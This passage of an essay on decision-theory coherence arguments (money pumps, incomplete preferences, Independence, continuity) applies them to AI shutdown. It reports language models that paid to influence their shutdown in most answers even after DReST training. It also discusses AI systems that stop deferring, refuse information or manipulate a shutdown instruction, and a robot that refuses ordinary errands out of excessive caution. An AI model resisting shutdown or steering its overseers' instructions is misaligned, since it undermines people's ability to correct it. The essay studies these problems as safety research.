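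If they start with anchovy three times out of four, the same agreement lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. If David gives up his veto with probability 1/3, the chance of anchovy stays at 3/4 and pepperoni again replaces mushroom. David's average then rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps in an agent's ranking are unstable, because the agent gains by committing itself to a ranking that fills them. They present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. For instance, the friends plan ahead when they make their agreement but consider only one swap at a time when they trade. People with different beliefs about the coming offers may also fail to agree on terms. They reply to the first problem by arguing that a designer or a training process could do the planning for a short-sighted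 agent, which is a realistic possibility for AI.

But the friends lose out because they refuse every swap between pizzas they don't rank. An agent that compares whole plans would notice that each friend does better if it accepts both swaps than if it refuses both, and it could choose that plan without permanently ranking the pizzas.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends Thornley's policy to plans with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable under its preferences and follows any of them that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events intervene. If the agent makes a new plan at each step, the proof requires that an event's probability not depend on what the agent plans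 to do afterward. If the agent uses backward induction, the proof does not need this condition. The proof also replaces Thornley's transitivity assumption with a weaker one, that no cycle of preferences and ties contains a strict preference.

### Does the policy fill the gaps by itself?

Thornley's policy might gradually have the same effect as the friends' agreement. Suppose the woman has the album and turns down the egg with $50. The policy then requires her to turn down the egg with any smaller sum. As commenters had told Thornley, enough unexpected offers could make her look as if her preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

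Petersen, in a section written with Eric Chen, replies that for choices the agent foresees, we should distinguish what its preferences permit from what it happens to do. A mule that can't rank hay and water picks one arbitrarily and walks toward it. Once we see which way it is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but its preferences are as incomplete as before.

That reply doesn't cover options the agent had never considered, so Petersen proves limits on how far the gaps in the agent's ranking can fill in some of those cases. If no new options appear, none of the gaps fill. If new options appear, the number of mutually unranked options sets a permanent upper bound on how far the gaps can fill, and some sets of options remain unranked however many choices the agent makes.

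A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the first moment. The objection has some force for shutdown. A system could equally well have picked a plan that ended sooner, but if it arbitrarily picked a longer one, it may carry that plan out steadily even when an operator wants to switch it off halfway through.

Bales suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model behavior. Thornley asks whether an AI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility, whereas Bales wants to predict what it will do and so treats a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. Bales doesn't develop the point, but the example of the egg and the album suggests how the argument might go. An observer who watches only the second step of the pump sees the woman take the album over the egg alone every time,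 and can model her as preferring it. But if the observer also offers her the same two things with no earlier step, she will sometimes take the egg, and the model will fail. Treating preferences as dispositions therefore doesn't remove the gap unless we ignore some of the situations in which she could choose. Bales also notes that formal models exist for agents that satisfy neither completeness nor continuity, though they may be of little help in predicting what an AI will do.

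### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley has a practical reason for defending gaps, since they might keep an AI from resisting shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, ending when someone shuts it down. A POST agent prefers good work to bad when two runs are equally long, but has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

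An agent that was indifferent between short and long runs would still have a reason to delay its shutdown. Suppose a short run can score 5 or 3 and a long run can score 9. If the agent was indifferent between the long run and the short run scoring 5, it would prefer the long run to the short run scoring 3. An agent with a preferential gap has no preference between the long run and either short run.

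In practice an agent is usually unsure how long it will run, so it has to choose between gambles. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. In one example from the team's tests, a model has to summarize a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend time on a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.10 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.50, so an ordinary maximizer writes it. A neutral agent doesn't, because the script lowers the score for both an early shutdown (from 3 to 1) and a late one (from 9 to 7).

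Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function called DReST to train this behavior, and first tried it on very simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The agent plays many rounds that look identical to it. In round i, its reward is its score, as a fraction of the best possible score for the run length it chose, multiplied by

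λ^(n − (i−1)/k)

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same run length, and k is the number of lengths available. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, the multiplier in the second round is about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't tell the rounds apart, so it can't alternate on purpose. It does best by choosing the length at random and then working as well as it can.

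Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They measured neutrality by how randomly the agent chose between run lengths. With two lengths, this measure is 1 for an even split and 0 for an agent that always picks the same length. They measured usefulness by comparing the agent's score with the best possible score for the run length it chose.

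An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported almost perfect neutrality for two small language models. It also reported that training cut the average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. In an update on October 7, 2026, the team said the order of the options had partly caused some of these results. They repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering.

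In the updated results, the four language models trained with DReST scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 for models trained with an ordinary reward. A perfectly random model would average about 0.90 on this test, because the team sampled only eight answers per question. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown, on the main test and on a second test where doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

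| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary reward | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST reduced how often every model paid to influence shutdown, but on the main test all four still did so in about two thirds of their answers or more. They almost never made the same kind of payment when it would have brought shutdown forward (at most 2.4% of answers). The models therefore learned to choose randomly between run lengths much better than they learned to ignore the probability of each length.

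General randomness doesn't explain the reduction. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* points out that two models fell below 50% on the small-gain test, which randomness alone couldn't cause. The trained models also still influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved the work at one run length without harming it at the other.

The choices between run lengths look like gaps rather than ties. In the example questions, the best long run scores three or four points more than the best short run. An agent that was merely indifferent at some exchange rate would nearly always favor one of them, but the trained models often chose each. When the run length was the same, they almost always preferred better work. Habryka had asked for a realistic example of a useful system with incomplete preferences, and these models are a modest one. However, developers had to create the gaps deliberately,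 since models trained with an ordinary reward nearly always chose one run length.

### What gaps cost

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that POST makes agents perform worse. In Thorstad's grid example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more steps and gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. If the short run yields one coin and the long run two, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the long run yielded 100 coins, it would average 50.5 instead of 100. It would still get the maximum usefulness score, because that measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad likens the agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that not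 paying makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too, and the team plans to test this. The loss should be smaller when the agent is choosing between gambles, because neutrality only rules out giving something up to change its run length, so the agent can still accept extra time that requires no sacrifice. But when extra time does require a sacrifice, a neutral agent loses out, as in the legal summary example, where it gives up 0.40 points of expected score.

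Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends partly on how reliably training can produce the gaps. POST is meant as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals, so it is of little use if it is as hard to instill as the right goals. Thornley hypothesizes that it is easier, because developers can directly observe how long a run lasts and so reward the behavior accurately. The team has not yet tested this.

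## Must an agent value each possible state separately from the others?

An agent that ranks every pair of options without cycles may still not maximize expected utility. It must also satisfy Independence, which means judging what happens in one possible state without considering what would have happened in the others. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many sensible people take the other states into account.

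A lottery has 100 tickets, all equally likely to win. People choose between the top two options in the table, and then between the bottom two:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky million | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| 11% chance of $1 million | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10% chance of $5 million | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

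Many people take the sure million over the risky one, but the 10% chance of $5 million over the 11% chance of $1 million.

Within each pair, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option you choose. The options differ only on the other 11 tickets, where the choice is between a certain million and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. Under Independence, your preference between those two should decide your choice in both pairs. No utilities can fit the common pattern, because preferring the sure million requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires the reverse.

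*Replies to Commentators* (Buchak, 2017) describes the reasoning behind the pattern. When both options will probably pay nothing, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so one might as well try for the larger prize. When one option guarantees a million, its much higher minimum outweighs everything else. In a 1968 experiment that Buchak cites, only 40% of subjects made Allais's choices, but 80% found this reasoning more logical than the case for Independence (50% in a second version of the experiment). People also tend to keep these preferences after hearing the argument against them, unlike intransitive preferences.

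A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses: call the preferences irrational, redescribe the prizes until the preferences fit, or give up expected utility, as Buchak does.

### Weighing the states together

Buchak's replacement is risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome and adds each step up in utility to the next better outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. An outcome's weight therefore depends on the chance of getting something strictly better as well as on its own probability, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. Pruss's method for valuing gambles with incoherent credences uses the same steps, with a credence in place of r(p).

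If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that r(p) = p², and that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Then the options are worth:

- Sure million: 1
- Risky million: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- 11% chance of $1 million: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- 10% chance of $5 million: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The agent makes the same choices as many of Allais's subjects. With this r, an option's value equals the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse outcome, so a small chance of getting nothing lowers that value considerably.

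Her choices cause no trouble when she makes them one at a time. She ranks every pair of options without cycles and never prefers an option that is worse in every state.

However, she has to know exactly what each prize is worth. Suppose a million will turn out to be worth either 0.8 or 1.2, with equal probability, because she can't tell how her life would go if she were rich. An expected-utility maximizer can still treat it as worth 1. For the risk-weighted agent, the sure million is now worth 0.8 + 0.5² × 0.4 = 0.9 and the risky million about 0.911, so she gambles in both pairs. The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised this problem. They found that if each prize's worth follows a bell curve with a spread of 0.2 or more, no exponent in r reproduces Allais's pattern. Buchak replies that people take the stated prizes at face value, and that more realistic, lopsided curves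 restore the pattern. Her reply may explain the choices of Allais's subjects, but an agent of this kind still can't value one part of a problem until it knows what the other parts contain.

### A choice that comes later

Now suppose the draw happens in two stages. The agent first learns whether the winning ticket is numbered 1 to 89. If it is, she receives $1 million. If it isn't, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million.

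Before the draw, she wants to take the certain million if she reaches that choice, because this plan is worth 1 and the plan to gamble is worth 0.9901. But if she considers only the outcomes still possible when she gets there, the certain million is still worth 1, while the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she gambles.

If she foresees this, she will pay any fee below 0.0099 in utility to have the later choice removed, because she otherwise expects only 0.9901. A fee of 0.009, for example, leaves her with 0.991 for certain. But this strategy is dominated, since she could have had the full million in every state by keeping her money and then taking the certain million.

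Gustafsson's pump for Independence in *Money-Pump Arguments* has this form. Someone else with Allais's preferences might prefer the certain million at the later choice, and she would escape this pump. But if tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing, she wants to gamble before the draw, expects to choose the certain million after it, and pays to bind herself to the gamble. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes an agent of this type, Frieda.

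Gustafsson also has a single pump that works against both kinds of agent. A coin toss decides whether the agent holds the risky million or the 11% chance of $1 million. After the toss, a trader will offer to exchange the risky million for the sure one, or the 11% chance for the 10% chance of $5 million, for a fee of 0.005. She would accept, because with the utilities above these exchanges are worth 0.0099 and 0.0079 to her. But before the toss she has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, whether or not she plans to trade. At that point the fee would bring her no improvement, so she will pay the trader 0.004 in advance not to make the offer, even though she could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

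These pumps establish slightly less than the axiom. They show that someone who prefers A to B shouldn't prefer a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C, but the axiom also rules out having no preference between the mixtures. If she is indifferent between them, Gustafsson makes A slightly worse, so that A is still better than B but its mixture is now worse than B's, and the pump works again. If there is a preferential gap between them, the argument has to assume completeness.

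### Keeping to the plan

The agent in the two-stage draw predicts what she will prefer later and takes that prediction as given. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, and it often prevents losses. Buchak gives the example of Jacob, who values every dollar equally and also uses r(p) = p². One bookmaker will sell him a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 with probability 0.3, and another will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Jacob would reject either offer on its own, since he would pay at most 9 cents for the bet and wants at least 51 cents to take on the risk of paying out. If he knows that both offers are coming, he can buy the bet and then sell it, earning 40 cents for certain. Foresight is enough here because he will be glad to sell the bet once he has bought it.

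In the two-stage draw, the agent foresees that she will abandon her plan. Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that she could instead be resolute, meaning that she adopts the plan she likes best at the start and carries it out. She then refuses to pay the fee. If she reaches the later choice, she takes the certain million, although she would gamble if someone offered her the same choice on its own.

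Hammond's theorems exclude resolute choice. In McClennen's reconstruction, they require an agent to be sophisticated and to end up doing what it would have chosen if it had settled everything at the outset. Given some technical assumptions, only an expected-utility maximizer can always meet both requirements. An agent with Allais's preferences has to give up one of them, and a resolute agent gives up sophistication.

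Critics of resolute choice think that it becomes irrational when the time comes to act. At the later choice the agent prefers the gamble, all things considered, and tickets 1 to 89 can no longer affect her. Gustafsson examines several ways she might keep to her plan anyway:

- She could simply act against her preference, but by then the plan no longer serves her ends.
- She could change her preferences to fit the plan. But if she has to change them to avoid a loss, there was presumably something wrong with them.
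- She could make herself unable to deviate. That would be an extra option, which the original problem didn't include and which might have a cost.
- She could care about keeping to plans for its own sake, which Gustafsson considers as irrational as caring about sunk costs.

This criticism is stronger here than against Thornley's policy for agents with preferential gaps, because that policy never makes an agent act against a preference. A resolute agent with r(p) = p², however, has to turn down a gamble she values at 1.65 and take a million she values at 1.

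*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* replies that the money pump and the criticism of resolute choice depend on different views about what the agent ultimately wants. If she wants some prospects for their own sake, such as the security of a guaranteed million, she does nothing wrong by paying for the prospect she most wants at the time, even if another course would have left her richer in every state. If she ultimately wants only outcomes, such as money, then paying the fee is clearly a mistake. But her ranking of gambles is then just one acceptable way of pursuing money, and she can depart from it without acting against any of her ends. The paper compares an agent who wants only outcomes to a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies, choosing between 40 cookies and a coin toss for 100. Neither choice is irrational, so a monster that leans toward the coin toss can still reasonably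 take the 40.

This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but the coherence argument is meant to predict what AI systems will do. Omohundro's idea that machines will repair their own weaknesses gives some reason to expect resolute ones. Suppose a machine with r(p) = p² can rewrite itself before the two-stage draw. If it makes itself resolute, it gets the plan worth 1. If it becomes an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities, it will gamble at the later choice, because 10/11 × 2 is more than 1. By its present standard, that plan is worth only 0.9901, so the better repair is to become resolute and keep its attitude to risk. Bales makes a similar point about an AI with cyclic preferences. If it builds a successor without the cycle, the successor may pay for changes that the original thinks make things worse.

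### Policies chosen before any evidence

Updateless decision theory, which grew out of work on the foundations of AI, takes resolute choice further. An updateless agent chooses a policy before it learns anything, specifying what it will do after each possible observation, and then follows that policy. Even after it learns that tickets 1 to 89 have lost, it keeps taking them into account.

Gustafsson's money pumps assume Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that a rational agent judges each choice afresh. *On Money-Pump Arguments* points out that updateless agents reject this premise. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the premise amounts to assuming agents have no memory. That is an overstatement, because an agent can remember every earlier offer and still think none of them matters now.

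Bales mentions a suggestion by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that the coherence argument fails under updateless decision theory, a rival to the standard decision theories. In the usual defense of Independence, the agent imagines learning that some states are no longer possible and then stops caring about them. An updateless agent keeps caring about them. It may still maximize expected utility, and updateless decision theory is usually stated as choosing the policy with the highest expected utility. But the threat of a sure loss gives the agent no reason to do so.

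Garrabrant's work on "geometric rationality" explores agents that multiply utilities where expected utility theory would add them. For example, if a couple rate a concert at 9 for her and 1 for him, and a football match at 1 for her and 8 for him, they might rank options by multiplying her expected utility by his. The concert then scores 9, the match 8, and a fair coin toss between them 5 × 4.5 = 22.5. This ranking violates independence, which requires anyone who prefers the concert to the match to also prefer it to a coin toss between the two. If the coin picks the match, a couple who judge each choice afresh will want to toss again, because 22.5 is more than 8, while a couple who stick to the plan they made before the toss will go to the match.

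Violating Independence may barely change the observable behavior of an agent that chooses one policy for all its decisions. Suppose a coin toss wins 2.5 units of utility or loses 1, and results add up over several tosses. An agent with r(p) = p² values a single toss at −1 + 0.5² × 3.5 = −0.125 and declines it. It values two tosses together at about 0.19 and a hundred at about 65, compared with expected winnings of 75 for the hundred. Wins and losses tend to cancel out over many tosses, so the risk is smaller relative to the expected winnings. An agent that treats its whole future as a single gamble could therefore behave much like an expected-utility maximizer, as long as its individual gambles are small and independent.

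### Turning down free information

We can also think of the two-stage draw as an offer of free information. The agent can choose between the sure million and the risky million now, or first find out whether the winning ticket is numbered 1 to 89. If she knows that she will judge the later choice afresh, she prefers not to find out, and she will give up as much as 0.0099 to remain ignorant. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximizer never expects to lose by accepting free information, provided it is certain to update by conditionalization. A resolute agent has no reason to refuse the information either, because she can look at it and keep to her plan.

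Neth (2025) applies this to a proposal for keeping AI under human control in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. In a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. For example, Rob, an AI assistant, can book Alice an expensive hotel, do nothing, or propose the booking and let her decide. Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking it outright has an expected utility of 10. Proposing it has an expected utility of 18, because there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Rob therefore lets her decide, and for the same reason has no incentive to disable its off switch.

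Neth objects that this result relies on the AI valuing information, but agents that violate Independence sometimes don't value it. An agent may also refuse free information if it isn't certain that it will update by conditionalization. A realistic AI should have some doubt about this, because exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general.

Neth is right that Good's theorem offers no guarantee for risk-weighted agents, but risk-weighting alone won't stop Rob from deferring in the hotel example. If Alice approves exactly those bookings that are good for her, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives in every state, and risk-weighted agents never rank such an option below the alternatives.

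The result may not hold if Alice's answers can be wrong. In another of Neth's examples, the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, and an expected-utility maximizer stops deferring when her error rate exceeds about 1.2%. If Rob uses r(p) = p² instead, the limit rises to about 2%, because he gives more weight to the bad outcomes Alice could face if he books without asking. Giving up Independence can therefore make an AI more willing to defer in some cases, although it makes the AI less willing to learn in others.

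### Four kinds of separability

The accuracy argument for probabilism requires adding up values across states, even though it involves no sequence of choices. Suppose a forecaster with credence 0.6 in rain uses the risk function r(p) = p² and wants a low Brier penalty. If she reports 0.6, the penalty is 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't, which she considers as bad as a certain penalty of 0.36 − 0.6² × 0.20 = 0.288. If she reports 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 either way, and no other report is better by her standard. The Brier score therefore gives her a reason to misreport her credence, which strict propriety was supposed to prevent.

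Separability across propositions matters less because the accuracy theorem holds without additivity, as *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) notes. The table compares these conditions with the package principle and with separability across moments of choice.

| Separability across | Where it enters | Cost of dropping it | Does the conclusion survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositions (additivity) | Accuracy argument | Strict propriety no longer follows from weak propriety and truth-directedness | Yes, given score continuity and strict propriety |
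| Bets (package principle) | Dutch book argument | A bet's price depends on what the agent already holds | No: some agents with incoherent credences avoid a sure loss |
| States (Independence) | Expected utility, and the expected scores in strict propriety | Parts of a gamble have no fixed value, and an agent that judges each choice afresh may refuse free information | No: the agent doesn't maximize expected utility, though it can still avoid options that are worse in every state |
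| Moments of choice (Decision-Tree Separability) | Money pumps for completeness and Independence | None for an agent whose only departure is preferential gaps, but an agent with Allais's preferences must sometimes act against a present preference | No: both pumps fail |

The money pump for Independence turns a difference between states into a difference between moments. By the time of the later choice, the chance of drawing tickets 1 to 89 is in the past, so an agent that ignores the past ignores those states too. The pump therefore supports separability across states only if we already assume separability across moments. The threat of a sure loss can't justify that assumption, because an agent that foresees its choices and keeps to its best plan doesn't suffer one.

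## Must an agent accept a small enough risk of any loss?

Under preference continuity, someone who would like a holiday will risk a broken leg for it if the risk is small enough. A woman violates continuity if she would enjoy the holiday but stays at home whenever going carries any chance of a broken leg, even one in a trillion. She puts the safety of her leg strictly before holidays and money.

People can also violate the axiom in the opposite direction. A man who puts the holiday first in the same way would give up his evening at home for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the holiday, even if he would break his leg if he didn't get it.

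### A penny for any risk

Bales takes from Gustafsson the closest thing to a money pump for such agents. Applied to the woman, it has three steps:

1. She prefers the evening at home to any holiday that puts her leg at risk.
2. She prefers a safe holiday to the evening at home, even if the holiday costs her a penny.
3. By transitivity, she prefers the safe holiday without the penny to the risky holiday with it.

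If she has booked a holiday with a 10% risk of a broken leg, she will therefore pay a penny to remove the risk. She will pay the same price to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% or any other risk, however small. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation.

The second step needs its own assumption, which Bales calls unidimensional continuity. There must be a slightly worse version of the holiday that she still prefers to the evening at home. This assumption involves no probabilities, so it doesn't just restate the axiom. It would fail if the holiday were made worse by the loss of a penny and she also put money strictly before holidays, since she would then rather stay at home than lose the penny.

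An expected-utility maximizer also buys protection, but only when the risk is large enough to justify the price. If a broken leg is as bad for him as losing $50,000, he will pay a penny to remove a risk of breaking his leg if it is greater than one in five million, but not if it is smaller.

The woman's payments aren't a sure loss, though they may look foolish. Suppose the risk is 0.01% and depends on which of 10,000 tickets is drawn. If she pays, she is a penny poorer on 9,999 tickets and much better off on the one where she would otherwise have broken her leg, so neither choice dominates the other. The trader can't repeat the sale either, because she would first have to take the risk back, and no sum of money would persuade her to do that.

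Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, extend de Finetti's betting argument without assuming continuity, completeness or transitivity. Roughly, they call preferences coherent if no finite set of swaps the agent would accept adds up to a loss. They prove that any coherent preferences can be extended to complete ones, and that these maximize an expected value that may include infinitesimal and infinite numbers.

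For example, suppose a pointer can stop at any of infinitely many points on a dial, and an agent is offered a free bet that pays a prize if the pointer stops exactly at north. The agent may prefer the bet to nothing, because it can't lose money by taking it, and yet prefer a cent to the bet, however large the prize. An infinitesimal probability fits both preferences, but no ordinary probability does. If the probability is zero, the bet is worthless, and if it is any ordinary positive number, a large enough prize makes the bet worth more than a cent.

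The theorem assumes that payoffs are already on a linear utility scale and that gambles can be added together, which brings in the package principle. Even with these assumptions, avoiding sure loss doesn't establish continuity.

### Utilities as ordered lists

In 1954 Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility when continuity is dropped. In the version stated in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), an agent satisfies the other three axioms if and only if ordered lists of expected utilities can represent its preferences. The agent compares two lists as a dictionary orders words, by the first entry where they differ. Such utilities are called lexicographic.

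Suppose a delivery robot puts avoiding injuries strictly before delivering parcels:

| Route | Chance of injuring nobody | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 99.90% | 40 |
| Back street | 99.91% | 2 |
| Canal path | 99.91% | 3 |

The robot takes the canal path, giving up 37 parcels to gain a hundredth of a percentage point of safety. It uses the number of parcels only to choose between the two safer routes.

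This robot never prefers an option that is worse in every state, because averaging the lists preserves their order. It also satisfies Independence, so the money pump for agents with Allais's preferences doesn't work on it. It is a counterexample to the claim that every agent other than an ordinary expected-utility maximizer will follow a dominated strategy.

An observer might still mistake the robot for a maximizer. A maximizer that multiplies the chance of injuring nobody by some weight and adds the number of parcels will also take the canal path if the weight is above 370,000. A smaller difference in safety would require a larger weight, and no finite weight works for every difference. But if the robot can't detect differences smaller than one in a million and never has more than 100 parcels at stake, any weight above 100 million reproduces all its choices.

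This supports another of Bales's suggestions, to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption in models of AI without claiming that sure losses justify it. Assuming continuity doesn't make the robot less extreme, since a maximizer with a weight of 100 million gives up just as many parcels.

### Which losses come first?

The woman refuses any risk of a broken leg but might accept some risk of a bruise. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) discusses an argument by the philosopher Larry Temkin that makes it hard to draw a line between such losses. Suppose we arrange outcomes in a long series from the holiday down to the broken leg, each slightly worse than the one before. It seems reasonable to give up any outcome in the series for a 90% chance of the next better one and a 10% chance of the next worse one.

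Given transitivity and Independence, someone who accepts these gambles, each a 10% risk of falling one step for the chance to rise one step, must also accept about a 1.1% risk of falling two steps, a 0.12% risk of falling three, and a one-in-four-billion risk of falling ten. If the broken leg is ten steps down, she must therefore accept a small enough risk of it.

*Value and Unacceptable Risk* suggests questioning the principle about modest gambles because it leads to a sorites, the kind of paradox in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Someone who keeps the other axioms and still refuses every risk of a broken leg must reject one of the modest gambles, so at some point in the series she will accept no risk of an outcome only slightly worse than the one she has. That is coherent, but drawing the line at that particular point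 is hard to justify.

### Without completeness as well

An agent can violate both continuity and completeness. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) represents such an agent's preferences with a partially ordered vector space. Each prospect corresponds to a point, a gamble to a weighted average of points, and some pairs of points are unranked.

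Suppose the delivery robot also cares about keeping quiet and has no exchange rate between noise and parcels. We can still predict that it will take the safest route, and that among equally safe routes it won't choose one that is both noisier and worse for deliveries than another. But if one of these equally safe routes delivers five parcels noisily and another delivers three quietly, we can't use the model to predict which it will take.

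Bales worries that we may be able to predict little about an AI's behavior from models with so few axioms. We can predict more if we know the order of the list. For example, if the chess robot ranks leaving its off switch alone above winning games, it won't touch the switch even to win 900 million more.

### A proposal for AI assistants

Some researchers want AI systems to violate continuity by having "non-Archimedean" utilities, in which some values are infinitely larger than others. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the model in which a robot, Rob, can act, do nothing or let a person, Alice, decide. In the extended model, Rob learns Alice's preferences from her choices, and Alice sometimes makes mistakes.

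Their first result is that if a robot is certain what she wants and she sometimes makes mistakes, deferring to her is never its best option. Suppose it is certain that an action is worth 10 to her and that doing nothing is worth 4. If she picks the better option nine times out of ten, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, which is less than 10, so the robot acts without asking. Uncertainty about what she wants can give the robot a reason to defer, as it did for Rob.

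The second result concerns incomplete preferences. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting people say that they can't compare the answers. Someone forced to choose anyway may pick differently on different occasions. A robot that assumes people's preferences are complete will treat this inconsistency as error, which again gives it a reason not to defer. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to report that two options are incomparable.

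Benavoli and colleagues use lexicographic utilities when the person can tell the robot to shut down. They assume that preferences about shutdown and the task are independent, so that their values add up. If a task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 11 for following the instruction is enough to make the robot obey. But if disobeying lets it complete three such tasks, worth 30 in total, the bonus is too small. With no limit on the number of tasks, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus would make the robot obey but leave it unable to tell good work from bad, because infinity plus 10 is no more than infinity plus 3. Lexicographic utilities avoid both problems by ranking options on obedience first and using the value of the work only to break ties.

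The word "requires" in the title is too strong for this last step. If the total value of the robot's work has an upper limit, a large enough finite bonus produces the same choices. For example, if each later task counts for 10% less than the one before, an endless series of tasks worth 10 each is worth only 100 in total, so a bonus of 101 is enough.

To get this result, Benavoli and colleagues also assume utilitarianism, expected-utility maximization and Bayesian reasoning, and that human errors affect preferences about tasks but not about shutdown. They leave open how to build such a robot. Their model also takes the shutdown instruction as given. A robot that will obey either way has the same first entry whether the person tells it to stop or to continue, so it may try to influence her instruction to get more work done. They acknowledge a related problem. Their model leaves out time, and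 an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the shutdown button later.

### When the first priority is never certain

A strict first priority can also take up all of an agent's effort. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, a robot's highest rule is not to kill anyone, and its owner asks it to take the car and fetch coffee. Every drive carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot may refuse to go. The same problem arises whenever the available actions all differ even slightly on the first priority, because no two options are tied and the second entry never matters.

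Bales discusses an AI that places infinite value on some goal and meets a swindler who promises to advance that goal for £100. The AI would probably refuse because it could find a better way to spend the money on the same goal. This reasoning protects it from the swindler, but also suggests it would have nothing left for any lesser goal.

Benavoli and colleagues reply that a shutdown instruction is easier to handle than a rule against killing, because it is fairly clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. That helps, but a real robot can't be completely certain that it will hear the instruction. A robot that puts obedience strictly first would spend an hour testing its microphone instead of working, even if the test only raised the chance that it will obey from 99.9999% to 99.99991%.

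An obvious remedy is to ignore small differences in the first entry, and Shakerinava and colleagues mention an existing algorithm that allows some slack of this kind. But slack can bring back circular preferences. Suppose the delivery robot ignores differences in risk of up to 0.1 percentage points and chooses between two of these routes at a time:

| Route | Risk of injury | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
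| A | 0% | 1 |
| B | 0.08% | 2 |
| C | 0.16% | 3 |

It prefers B to A and C to B, because B delivers more parcels than A, and C more than B, and it ignores the difference in risk within each pair. But it prefers A to C, because the difference in risk between those two is too large to ignore. A trader can pump it just as the waiter pumped the pizza customer.

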